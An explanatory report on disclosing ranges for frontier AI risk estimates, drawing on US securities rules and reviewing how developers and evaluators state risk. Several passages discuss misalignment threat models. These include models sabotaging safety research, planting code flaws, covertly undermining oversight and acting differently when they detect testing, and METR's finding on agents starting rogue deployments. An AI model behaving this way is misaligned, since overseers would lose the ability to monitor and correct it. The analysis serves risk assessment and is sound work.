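# Disclosing reasonably likely ranges for frontier AI risk and safety estimates

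## What a disclosed range is and what it describes

Companies that develop the most capable AI models, often called frontier models, publish estimates of what those models can do and how much harm their release could cause. The estimate is often a single word, such as "low", or a single number. With a disclosed range, the developer instead publishes a lower and an upper value, explains what they cover, and states how likely the true value is to lie between them. The phrase "reasonably likely" comes from US securities law, which requires companies to tell investors about outcomes that fit that description. AI rules use other language, but the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for makers of the most advanced models on the EU market, already lists "X-Y%" among its examples of how to express a probability of harm, though it also accepts the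 word "moderate".

### One estimate, stated three ways

Take an invented case. A developer is about to release a model that writes software well, and its staff have estimated how much the model will add to ransomware losses among small businesses in one country. (Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) They could publish the result in any of these forms:

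- Added ransomware risk: low.
- Added ransomware losses: $40 million.
- Added ransomware losses: $15 million to $150 million over the twelve months after release, with $40 million as the best guess and an 80% probability that the true figure falls inside the range. The estimate covers the released version with its misuse filters on. It assumes that nobody steals the model's weights, the numbers that anyone would need to run a private copy, and it leaves out kinds of attack that criminals do not use today.

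Suppose the developer has also promised extra safeguards if added losses look likely to exceed $100 million. A reader given only the word "low" cannot check that promise or tell whether "low" means the same as it did for the last model. The single figure of $40 million is more useful, because a reader can see that it is well below $100 million, compare it with last year's figure, or add it to estimates for other crimes. But the reader cannot tell from the figure alone whether it is based on two years of insurance data or a quick guess.

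With the range, the reader sees at once that the $100 million line falls inside it. If the developer has put half of the remaining 20% at each end, there is a 10% chance of losses above $150 million, so the chance of passing $100 million is at least 10% and probably a good deal more. The reader can also argue with the assumptions: anyone who thinks theft of the weights likely has a reason to distrust the upper end. And a developer that publishes many 80% ranges gives outsiders a way to score it, since about eight in ten should turn out to hold. (Scoring this one would take work, because nobody can rerun the year without the model to see what it added.)

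Numbers are not always better than words. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that risk management standards allow verbal, numerical and mixed measures, and do not require a single value. They also warn that a score can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. Some risks, such as humans losing control of an AI system, have no relevant historical data. A range with invented ends has no better basis than an invented number, and it may look more careful than it is.

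### A range of what?

The $40 million figure describes harm in the world, but much of what developers publish describes other quantities. Readers easily confuse these quantities, so four are worth distinguishing.

Capability is what the model can do when testers try hard to bring it out (capability elicitation). In the invented case, it might be the share of fifty network-intrusion tasks that the model completes. Propensity is how often the model does something its developer does not want when nobody has pushed it to. For example, an AI agent told to probe one network might attack another in three runs out of a thousand. The strength of safeguards is how much an attacker has to do to get past the model's refusals and filters. Risk of harm is the probability and severity of actual damage. The EU chapter similarly calls for developers to test a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances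 (what its tools and access let it do) and effects, and then to estimate the probability and severity of harm as a separate step.

Testers can measure capability, propensity and safeguards directly by running the model and counting what happens, but the results describe the test and may not match real use. Capability scores are often too low because testers may give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will have, as Ziosi and colleagues note. Safeguard tests can overstate protection if the people the developer hires to break the filters have less skill or patience than real attackers. The direction of error is harder to determine for propensity, because a model may behave differently in a staged situation than in ordinary use, especially if it can detect the staging.

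Before release, a developer has no harm from the model to count, and the gravest kinds of harm may never have occurred. To estimate risk, the developer has to build a risk model, which is a chain of estimates: how many criminals there are, how many will use the AI model, how much it helps them at each step of an attack, how often the attack succeeds, and how much harm a successful attack does. Capability results inform one or two of these estimates. Uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model than without it, inform the same estimates more directly, but neither kind of evidence settles the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world risk.

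A developer can honestly publish a narrow range for capability beside a very wide one for risk. The risk range may also widen as models improve. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) turned experts' uncertainty into probability distributions of yearly damage for nine attack scenarios, at three levels of AI capability. In almost every scenario, the distribution widened as capability rose. The four factors in the calculation contributed about equally to the spread, which suggests that better capability tests alone would not narrow it much.

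### Four terms that look alike in print

A point estimate is the developer's best guess, given as a single value. The developer can put at least three kinds of range around it, which mean different things but are all written as a pair of numbers.

| Term | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | This value is the best guess | The model completes 60% of intrusion tasks |
| Confidence interval | The procedure behind the range captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples | 30 successes in 50 tasks give a 95% interval of 46% to 74% |
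| Credible interval | The range holds the true value with a stated probability, given a model, prior beliefs and data | Given the risk model and expert judgement, added losses lie between $15 million and $150 million with 80% probability |
| Sensitivity range | Results spread this far when the analyst changes assumptions within plausible limits | Losses run from $20 million to $80 million as the share of criminals who use the model goes from 5% to 20% |

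The 95% in a confidence interval describes the method used to compute it. If testers repeatedly drew fifty new tasks from the same pool and computed an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the model's true success rate. The interval in the table extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of 60%, where the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 0.069. Strictly, the interval does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 46% and 74%, although most people will read it that way.

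A credible interval does support that kind of statement, but it requires a starting belief. An analyst who begins by treating every success rate as equally likely, and then sees the same 30 successes in 50 tasks, gets a range of roughly 46% to 72%. This nearly matches the confidence interval, and the two would be closer still with more tasks. The choice between them starts to matter when there is no sample to repeat, as is usually the case with risk. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) finds confidence intervals suitable for a question like how often an AI system diagnoses a disease correctly, where someone can draw a random sample of diagnoses. It reports that risk scientists often recommend subjective probabilities, meaning stated degrees of belief, for uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge. It also describes a looser form, the interval probability, in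 which the assessor gives a range such as "between 1% and 5%" because the evidence does not support choosing one value.

A sensitivity range has no probability attached. Its width depends on which assumptions the analyst chose to vary and by how much, so varying one assumption while holding ten fixed will produce a range that looks reassuringly narrow. In the invented case, the sensitivity range runs from $20 million to $80 million, below the developer's $100 million threshold, while the credible interval crosses that threshold. If the developer published the sensitivity range without its label, the whole estimate would appear to fall below the threshold.

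### "Reasonably likely" and the worst case

An outcome is reasonably likely when it is probable enough that a sensible reader would want to know about it, even if it probably won't happen. The phrase comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which set the threshold lower than "more likely than not" in its *Commission Statement About Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition* (January 2002). In a later rule, published in the Federal Register as *Management's Discussion and Analysis, Selected Financial Data, and Supplementary Financial Information* (2021), the SEC excluded events whose chance is remote and declined to set a percentage. An AI developer that borrowed the standard would therefore have to choose its own figure, such as 80% or 90%, and publish it with the range.

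The worst case can fall far outside such a range. Suppose the ransomware example also included a 1-in-1,000 chance that criminals use the model to build a self-spreading attack costing $20 billion. Because that event is remote, including it would barely move the $150 million upper end. But it would add $20 million to average losses (0.001 × $20 billion), half as much as the developer's best guess for everything else. The SEC rejected a test that weighs probability against magnitude, agreeing with commenters that the test could bring in large but improbable events. Leaving those events out may be sensible for investors reading an annual report. But improbable disasters are much of what people worry about with frontier AI, so a developer that publishes a reasonably likely range should also give readers a separate statement about catastrophe.

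Even that statement would be incomplete. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that estimating frontier AI risk takes more than assigning probabilities to known events, because nobody can list all the relevant events in advance. The upper end of a range cannot account for a scenario that the people who built the risk model did not think of.

### What a usable range has to state

A pair of numbers becomes usable when the developer publishes five things with it.

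- The quantity, in units that a reader could check. Labels are often too loose for this. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, trace the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, back to accuracy on the "advanced-math" part of one version of the test, MATH-500.
- The time period. A 2% chance of a serious incident each year comes to nearly 10% over five years, if the yearly chance stays the same. A range also goes stale, and the EU chapter asks developers to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for accepting a risk would stop holding.
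- The model version and the safeguards. A range for a model with its filters on says little about the same model after someone has found a way around them.
- The probability that the range holds, and which kind of range it is. If it is a sensitivity range, the developer should say outright that it has no such probability.
- The sources of uncertainty that the range leaves out.

The last item is the easiest to skip, but it can take just one sentence. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on alignment training, gives 95% confidence intervals and notes that they capture only variation across test prompts or items. They leave out errors in the judge's grading, differences between training runs with different random seeds, and chance variation in which of a model's several answers to a prompt is its worst. A reader who knows this will not take a gap between two models' intervals as proof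 that one training method is better.

Several of these items already appear in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for developers that includes the exact model version, the safety mitigations active during testing, a measure of uncertainty and the number of test runs. The checklist covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capability, so it addresses how to report a measurement but not how to report a risk. Much published testing fails to meet even less demanding requirements. Reuel and colleagues examined about 100,000 reported results across 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic detail that another team would need to repeat the test.

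### Where a range would appear

Ranges about one model fit most naturally in its system card, the report that a developer usually publishes at release on the model's tests and safeguards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) treats "model report", "model card" and "system card" as names for the same kind of document. The EU code also requires a Model Report, which a speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, calls "basically system cards". However, the EU version goes to the regulator, so a range in it would not necessarily reach the public. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), published the year before the code appeared, proposed a similar restriction of risk assessments to governments, other participating developers and independent experts.

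A risk report has a wider scope than a system card, which mostly contains measurements. In risk reports, a developer argues at regular intervals for its view of how large the risk from its models is, so a modelled quantity such as the ransomware losses is more likely to appear there.

Both documents matter because of safety thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. The $100 million threshold in the invented case is unusual because it is set on risk. Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier developers mainly rely on capability thresholds, and the European Commission chapter also defines its risk tiers by capability, with risk estimates as an optional addition. A range of dollar losses cannot show whether a model has crossed a threshold defined by completed intrusion tasks. The developer would have to publish a range for the capability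 itself or explain how the losses relate to that capability.

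## Where the idea comes from and who asks for ranges

Since 2001, US securities regulators have been trying to make companies explain how much their most uncertain figures could change. Many figures in company accounts are estimates, such as how many products customers will return or what a factory will earn over its remaining life. In December 2001, as the energy company Enron was collapsing, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued brief "cautionary advice" about such estimates. PLI's *The New MD&A Rule*, an article from a legal training organisation, traces the advice to a fear that investors would lose confidence if results changed suddenly and nobody had warned them that the figures might change.

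The rule that came from that advice is probably the closest existing template for a disclosed range. The SEC took almost twenty years to adopt it and left out the passage about the upper and lower ends of a range.

### The rule in four steps

The rule is Item 303(b)(3) of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's disclosure requirements for public companies. It took effect in February 2021 and applies to Management's Discussion and Analysis (MD&A), the part of an annual report in which managers explain the accounts. A company applies it roughly as follows.

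1. It picks out its critical accounting estimates. These involve significant uncertainty and have had, or are reasonably likely to have, a material effect on the company's finances. (Information is material when a reasonable investor would consider it important in deciding how to vote or invest.)
2. It explains why each estimate is uncertain.
3. It reports how much the estimate, or the assumptions behind it, have changed over a relevant period.
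4. It shows how sensitive the reported amount is to the methods and assumptions that produced it.

The company must provide this information only where it is material and "reasonably available", and the SEC applied that limit to explanations in words as well as to numbers. Some commenters had asked for an exemption where a calculation was impracticable. The SEC answered that the information in such cases would not, in practice, be reasonably available.

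Step 4 produces a sensitivity range, or sometimes only one end of one, because a company can change a single assumption, report the new result and stop there. No step requires a lower and an upper value for the estimate itself.

### The range in the 2002 proposal

The SEC's *Disclosure in Management's Discussion and Analysis* (2002), an earlier proposed rule, went further. It would have covered an estimate if the company had made assumptions about matters that were highly uncertain at the time, and if a different estimate it could reasonably have used, or a reasonably likely later change, would have a material effect on how its finances looked. A matter was highly uncertain if it depended on distant events that might never happen, or if nobody could readily calculate it using accepted methods or derive it from the data with some precision. The SEC expected most companies to have three to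 five such estimates.

The SEC also observed that managers making such judgements typically develop a range where they think the answer should fall. Under its proposal, a company could have shown sensitivity in either of two ways. It could raise and then lower its most important assumption by amounts that were reasonably possible within a year, and report both results. Or it could replace its recorded estimate with the upper end of its range, calculate the effect on its finances, and then do the same with the lower end.

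The range in this second method ran to the ends of what was "reasonably possible", which in US accounting means more than remote but less than likely. The "reasonably likely" standard helped decide which estimates qualified but did not set the range, so a range could include outcomes that the company would not call reasonably likely. The SEC also wanted companies to give the probability of the changes they assumed, where they knew it, and would not accept changes too small to show the sensitivity.

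The SEC illustrated the proposal with three fictional companies. One of them, MQB, is a software publisher that lets shops return copies within 120 days. It estimates returns of $145 million for 2001 and subtracts that amount from its sales. Its range is $130 million to $160 million, so operating income could be $15 million higher or lower. MQB also reports that it had estimated returns of $130 million for 1999 and $125 million for 2000, and that actual returns were $134 million and $129 million. Those errors are about 3%, while the new range allows 10% on either side, which suggests that the range is cautious. But MQB guessed too low both times, which a reader could not have learned from the range.

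Alphabetical makes electrical equipment with warranties that last up to ten years, so it has to estimate the price of copper that far ahead. Its managers think the price could fall by 30% or rise by 50% in the near term, which would cut its warranty costs by about $27 million or add about $45 million. An accurate range can be uneven, and a plus-or-minus figure would have hidden that costs could rise by more than they could fall.

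Betascott makes hard drives with equipment valued at $200 million in its accounts. It must write the equipment down if it expects the equipment to earn less than that. It expects slightly more, so it records no loss. If its forecast had been 10% lower, it would have recorded a loss of about $30 million and doubled its pre-tax loss for the year, while a higher forecast would have changed nothing. An AI developer is in Betascott's position when its best estimate falls just short of a safety threshold. Readers then need to know how small an error would reverse the decision, which they can't learn from even a good estimate of the most likely value.

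### What survived

The SEC never finalised the 2002 proposal, partly because, according to PLI, it concluded that its existing MD&A guidance already covered these estimates. In later guidance on applying the existing requirements, the SEC (2003) said companies should analyse how they arrived at an estimate, how accurate it had been in the past, how much it had changed and whether it was reasonably likely to change again. The SEC kept the idea of a range in an example about pensions. If reasonably likely changes in the long-term return on a pension plan's investments would have a material effect, the company should quantify that effect across "the range of reasonably likely outcomes".

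The 2021 item is shorter, and several parts of the earlier texts are missing from it.

| | 2002 proposal | 2003 guidance | Item 303(b)(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of a range | One of two ways to show sensitivity | In the pension example | Not mentioned |
| Past changes | Three years, with reasons (two for small companies) | Yes, no fixed period | Yes, over a "relevant period" |
| Past accuracy | Only in the MQB example | Yes | Not mentioned |
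| Probability of the assumed changes | If known or available | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Whether managers discussed the estimate with the board's audit committee | Yes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

When the SEC adopted the item, it described the item's principles as not materially different from the 2003 guidance. A company that publishes a range and a record of its past accuracy is therefore doing what the SEC has long recommended. However, the item doesn't mention either one, and a company can cite that as a reason for leaving them out.

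The 2002 proposal would also have required a company to report large changes in two assumptions that cancelled each other out, even if the estimate barely moved. This requirement would be useful for AI too. A developer might conclude that a new model is much more capable and that its new filters are much stronger, and publish the same risk estimate as last year. Readers would want to know about both changes, because the estimate would now depend much more heavily on the filters.

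### Two decades of boilerplate

The SEC had reason to be dissatisfied with companies' disclosures. In 2003 it reported that its staff had reviewed the annual reports Fortune 500 companies filed in 2002 and had sent more than 350 of the companies comments, many of them about MD&A. When it proposed the new item in 2020, it complained that companies often repeated the accounting policies already in the footnotes to their financial statements. PLI calls the disclosures "too often vague and uninformative".

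This evidence comes from a regulator and a trainer who read many filings, but neither gives a count. It mostly concerns the years when companies had only guidance to follow, so it cannot show whether the binding item has worked better. It does suggest that when companies are asked to explain their uncertainty but not told what they must disclose, they write a lot and give few numbers.

Many commenters on the 2020 proposal objected to parts of it. Some argued that assumptions affect one another, so a calculation that changes only one can confuse investors. Others feared that readers would treat a changed estimate as proof of an earlier mistake, or that the disclosure would expose companies to lawsuits. Many considered the numbers difficult to produce, and some wanted the disclosure to be in words only. Commenters also suggested alternatives, including rough ranges, because they considered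 exact sensitivities too hard to calculate.

The SEC replied that a change in an estimate does not imply that the earlier one was wrong. It also confirmed that its safe harbours, which protect eligible forward-looking statements against private lawsuits, would cover the new disclosures. An AI developer's lawyers would raise the same two worries about publishing a range and later revising it, and a rule for AI would need to address the risk of lawsuits.

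The SEC also declined to publish model disclosures, because it did not want companies to work from a checklist. This makes disclosures harder to compare, since each company can pick its own assumptions and period. In 2002 the SEC had considered a uniform test, such as a 10% change in either direction, but recognised that a fixed change might not be equally probable or meaningful for every company. The same problem would arise if all AI developers had to test, say, a doubling of the number of attackers. The uniform figure would help readers compare developers, but each developer would still need to give a range that fitted its own evidence.

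### Who asks AI developers for a range

Nobody appears to have proposed that AI developers publish "reasonably likely" ranges for risk under that name. There are several similar requests, which differ in what developers would disclose and to whom.

The EU code of practice comes nearest to requiring ranges. It permits, but does not require, a range for the probability of harm in the report to the regulator. In their checklist, McCaslin and colleagues ask for a measure of uncertainty only around benchmark scores. The proposal by Kolt and colleagues is more about who receives an estimate than whether it is given as a range.

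SaferAI, a French nonprofit, promotes the kind of quantitative risk management used in older industries. It wants developers to set a risk tolerance, preferably as a number, and to derive from it the levels of capability and protection they will monitor. The tolerance is a ceiling, so a single number is enough, and the range applies to the risk estimate that the developer compares with it. SaferAI's researchers led the cybersecurity study that turned experts' uncertainty into distributions of yearly damage, and a developer could read an 80% range off such a distribution.

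The AI Disclosures Project, a research programme at the Social Science Research Council in the United States, models its proposals on financial reporting. It argues mainly for standard, regular disclosure of the measurements that AI companies already use to run their systems. That would give regulators and the public more facts, but it is different from asking companies for a range for the risk of harm.

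Others have asked for a single probability without a range. In 2025 Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, urged AI companies to calculate the chance that they would lose control of a highly advanced system, much as physicists calculated before the first nuclear test whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A percentage would be easier to debate than an assurance that the system is safe, but a point estimate does not show how much evidence supports it.

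### The accounting rule applied to biological uplift

The following case and its figures are invented. A developer wants to know how much its model helps people without laboratory training to plan biological work that could cause harm. It recruits 200 people and gives them a harmless planning task as a stand-in. Half use the model and half use ordinary internet search. Experts pass 32 of the 100 plans written with the model and 20 of the 100 written without it, so the estimated uplift is 12 percentage points. The developer has promised extra safeguards if uplift reaches 15 points.

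| Step | What the developer would publish |
|---|---|
| Does the estimate qualify? | Yes. A short trial may represent real use poorly, and another reasonable estimate would cross the 15-point threshold |
| Why is it uncertain? | The trial had 200 participants, used a stand-in task and lasted two hours per person |
| How much has it changed? | A pilot with 40 people gave 6 points. The estimate rose to 12 after testers improved the instructions and enlarged the trial |
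| How sensitive is it to assumptions? | About 18 points if each person had a full day, and about 8 if the experts marked more strictly |
| What happens at the ends of the range? (2002 method) | The range is 4 to 20 points. At 4, the current safeguards would be enough. At 20, the developer would have to add more before release |

The range in the last row is an 80% confidence interval. The standard error of the difference is √(0.20 × 0.80 / 100 + 0.32 × 0.68 / 100), or about 6.1 percentage points, and an 80% interval extends 1.28 standard errors to either side. The interval covers only chance differences in who was in each group. If a full day would raise uplift to 18 points, the same sampling error would put the upper end at about 26, so readers should not treat 20 as a ceiling.

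Most of the accounting rule carries over with little change, but "material" needs a new definition. In company accounts, information is material if it would matter to an investor. In the table, an estimate is material if a different value would change the developer's decision about safeguards. A regulator could choose another test, such as whether a different value would change how a hospital or public health agency prepares.

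The abandoned 2002 method adds most in the last row. A developer could publish "4 to 20 points" and then act as though only its estimate of 12 mattered. That is harder to do if it also has to write down what it would do at 20. Writing this down also gives outsiders a specific question to ask, which is why the developer is content to release the model when part of its range is above its own threshold.

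### Where the comparison with accounting breaks down

MQB finds out within months how many copies came back. Even in the slow cases in the SEC's proposal, warranties of up to ten years and factory equipment that lasts about seven, the company eventually has an amount of money to compare with its estimate. Most estimates of catastrophic risk can't be checked this way. Suppose one developer puts the chance of a mass-casualty attack using its model at 1 in 100 per year, and another puts it at 1 in 10,000. The first estimate implies a chance of about 90% that ten years will pass without an attack, and the second about 99.9%, so ten years without one would barely help to show which estimate is better, even though they differ by a factor of a hundred.

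This especially weakens the third step of the rule. MQB's history shows whether its estimates were accurate. A history of catastrophe estimates would show that the developer had changed its mind, and perhaps why, but rarely whether its new estimate was more accurate. Uplift is a partial exception, because another team with access to the same model can repeat the trial and see whether it gets a result near 12 points. The accounting rule therefore transfers best to quantities that somebody can measure again, and least well to the probability of the rare disasters that those measurements are meant to help anticipate.

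The accounting rule also depends on an earlier obligation. MQB had to put a figure for returns into its accounts before it could report its sales, and it produced its range while choosing that figure. An AI developer keeps no accounts that require a figure for biological risk. A regulator that copied the accounting rule, including its limit to "reasonably available" information, would therefore have to require the estimate first. Otherwise, a developer that had never estimated the risk would have nothing to disclose, while one that had done the work would have to publish it.

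The two kinds of disclosure also serve different people. An investor who dislikes MQB's range can sell the shares, and an ordinary shareholder can lose no more than what they paid. People who would die in an engineered epidemic have no similar way to avoid the risk and will probably never read a system card. This is another reason for an AI rule not to copy the SEC's exclusion of remote events.

Publication can also do harm. A competitor might learn something from MQB's forecast of returns, but a detailed account of which assumptions raise biological uplift could show an attacker where the model helps most. A developer could publish the range and what it would decide at each end, and give the full sensitivity analysis only to a government body or vetted experts. The public would then have to trust those readers to notice if the range was too narrow.

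## How developers state risk now

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its second *Risk Report* (2026). The 186-page report on catastrophic risk covers the models that Anthropic had on 15 July and gives its conclusions in words such as "low" and "very low". The most capable of these models were Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which Anthropic has no plan to release, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

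Anthropic organises its assessment around threat models, accounts of how a particular catastrophe could happen. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists four. Some readers count three because they treat the two weapons categories as one.

| Threat model | What could go wrong | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment in high-stakes settings | A model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions and makes serious harm more likely later | Low |
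| Automated R&D | AI speeds up research so much that power shifts suddenly or people lose control of AI | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | A model helps people produce weapons that already exist | Low |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | A model stands in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons | No higher than low |

Cyberattacks are not among the core threat models, so none of these ratings covers ransomware losses. In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the omission odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks alone may not be catastrophic enough.

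### Nine factors and an overall rating

Anthropic's treatment of misalignment comes closest to a calculation. Anthropic calls a model's internal processing misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would object to it. Honest mistakes do not count. It defines the risk as the expected catastrophic harm from such processing after accounting for safeguards.

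Anthropic breaks this quantity down in three steps.

1. It separates out misalignment that somebody deliberately engineers, and harm that arrives by a route outside a list of eight. The eight routes include sabotaging safety research, planting flaws in code to help future models, and undermining decisions in major governments. Anthropic judges both of the separated risks to be low.
2. It divides what remains into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that is pervasive (it would show up across a broad range of situations), and unknown misalignment that depends on context (it would appear only in conditions narrow enough for testing to miss).
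3. For each kind, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment exists (p) by the harm expected if it does (h) and the share of that harm that nobody prevents (u).

The main part of the risk is then:

(p₁ × h₁ × u₁) + (p₂ × h₂ × u₂) + (p₃ × h₃ × u₃)

Anthropic fills in the formula with words.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability that it exists | Harm if it exists | Share of harm not prevented |
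|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No level given | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, argued together with harm | Low, argued together with probability | Low |

The levels in the last column restate Anthropic's claims about prevention. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment "likely to be mitigated", and harm from pervasive misalignment only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

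This breakdown is useful even without numbers, because a critic can accept the rating for known misalignment but dispute the one for context-dependent misalignment, where Anthropic claims less confidence than it does for pervasive misalignment. Mowshowitz does roughly this when he accepts that pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, but doubts that anyone would prevent the harm if it did exist, because the misalignment would already have escaped detection.

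Anthropic bases its "very unlikely" rating for pervasive misalignment on four arguments, two for "unlikely" and two for "somewhat unlikely". Nobody can check how it got from those ratings to the stronger one. Separate pieces of evidence can together support a stronger conclusion than any one of them does, but how much stronger depends on whether they are independent, and these four arguments are not fully independent. Several rely on the assumption that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without leaving evidence. Anthropic acknowledges that if this assumption is wrong, many of its other claims fail too.

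The overall rating has a similar problem. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. It gave the same reason in the system card for its later models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz objects that "very low" was never available, because Anthropic had rated deliberately engineered misalignment "low" on its own, and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. He is right if "low" and "very low" are steps on one scale. If Anthropic used "low" for engineered misalignment just to mean "small", there may be no contradiction, but readers can't tell which it meant.

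Mowshowitz does not think that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, and he describes the conclusion as "kind of vibey". He would be inclined to call the risk medium. It is hard to tell how much he and Anthropic disagree, because they could be using different words for the same probability, or neighbouring words for probabilities a hundredfold apart. The wording can also stay the same when the estimate changes. In April 2026, Anthropic called the overall risk from an earlier model, Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models".

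### Numbers for capability, words for risk

Anthropic publishes precise figures about what its models can do. One test, CoBench, uses problems from Anthropic's own work that its staff have since solved. A model's score is the share of problems for which it finds the underlying cause. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%.

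These figures are much more informative than "low", but they need careful interpretation. Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview could already solve reliably, which lowers that model's score in particular. Mythos 5 scored 4.5 percentage points below its predecessor. It could be worse at this task or just have had an unlucky set of attempts, and judging which is more likely requires knowing the uncertainty around that gap.

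Anthropic also has a numerical threshold for automated R&D, which is met when automating AI research doubles the pace of AI progress compared with the pace before AI began to help. Anthropic regards a doubling as an early warning. The danger it has in mind is far more extreme, equivalent to multiplying its effective resources by between a thousand and ten billion within a year.

There is a measured score, a threshold and a range for the size of the feared acceleration, but no probability of harm. Anthropic writes that the probabilities are difficult to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood", and calls impacts on this scale "at least plausible" once AI can do nearly all research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic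 risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic could publish its lack of consensus as a range. If some staff think the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 and others think it is 1 in 50, publishing both figures would show readers how much the staff disagree.

### What other developers publish

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published a safety framework that contains the company's safety thresholds. The table uses the 2025 versions, but companies revise these documents often.

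| Developer and document | Form of the conclusion | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, risk report (August 2026) | Words for the level of risk | Test scores and a threshold for the pace of progress |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework and system cards | Pass/fail against two capability levels, "High" and "Critical" | Test scores, some with confidence intervals |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework and model reports | Pass/fail against "critical capability levels", with an alert threshold set lower | Test scores and counts of tasks solved |
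| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Words: "moderate", "high" or "critical" risk | No numerical thresholds for these levels |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | Pass/fail against numerical limits | Rates of unwanted answers |

None of the four companies' frameworks gives a probability of harm, or a range of probabilities, for its levels. The intervals that do appear, as in some OpenAI system cards, are for test scores.

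A pass/fail result can cover quite different states of knowledge, even though it looks clearer than a verbal description. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology. OpenAI said this was a precaution, and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Another model might get the same label because the evidence was overwhelming. The label works well for showing which safeguards apply, but readers have to read the text around it to learn how sure OpenAI was.

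Meta's risk levels depend on judgement in a different way. A model is "critical" if it would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has described, and "high" if it would help significantly but not be enough. Analysts who agree about every test result could still disagree about whether the help was significant.

xAI comes closest to a rule that an outsider could check. Its framework requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted requests in a test, and to lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. However, these are limits on the model's behaviour. A model that answers 4% of dangerous requests passes, whether those answers would help an attacker a great deal or not at all.

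Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI examined such frameworks more systematically in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on principles from safety-critical industries. The criteria cover identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 52%.

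Risk analysis and evaluation was among the weak areas in SaferAI's scoring of company frameworks, and almost no company had set the numerical risk tolerance that SaferAI recommends. Without a stated tolerance, readers have nothing to compare a risk range with. The scores reflect SaferAI's preference for numbers, and they are based on what companies wrote down, which may not match how careful their staff are.

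### "Plausibly"

Independent evaluators use vague words too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study published in May 2026, assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR had access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. It wanted to know whether these agents might start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing.

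METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main finding as that the agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment. This finding is important, and METR had unusually good access, but "plausibly" could describe a chance of 1% or 0.01%. Suppose the figure is the yearly chance of a rogue deployment at each of the four companies, and that the companies' risks are independent. The chance of at least one rogue deployment in a year is then about 4% if the figure is 1%, and about 0.04% if it is 0.01%. A government might set up an emergency response to the higher risk but only ask for another study in a year for the lower one.

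"Plausibly" also covers only part of what a reader wants to know. Agents with the ability and a motive may still never act, and somebody may shut down a minimal rogue deployment before it does any damage. METR could keep "plausibly" for its overall summary and give a separate range for each of these steps, such as 5% to 40% (an invented range) for the chance that the agents had the ability. Readers could then see whether METR was mainly unsure about what the agents could do or about what they would try to do.

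### How readers interpret probability words

The problem is much older than AI. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to lead the office responsible, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent had in mind odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, and the official had assumed much lower odds. When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, a disagreement they had not noticed because the phrase fit all their estimates.

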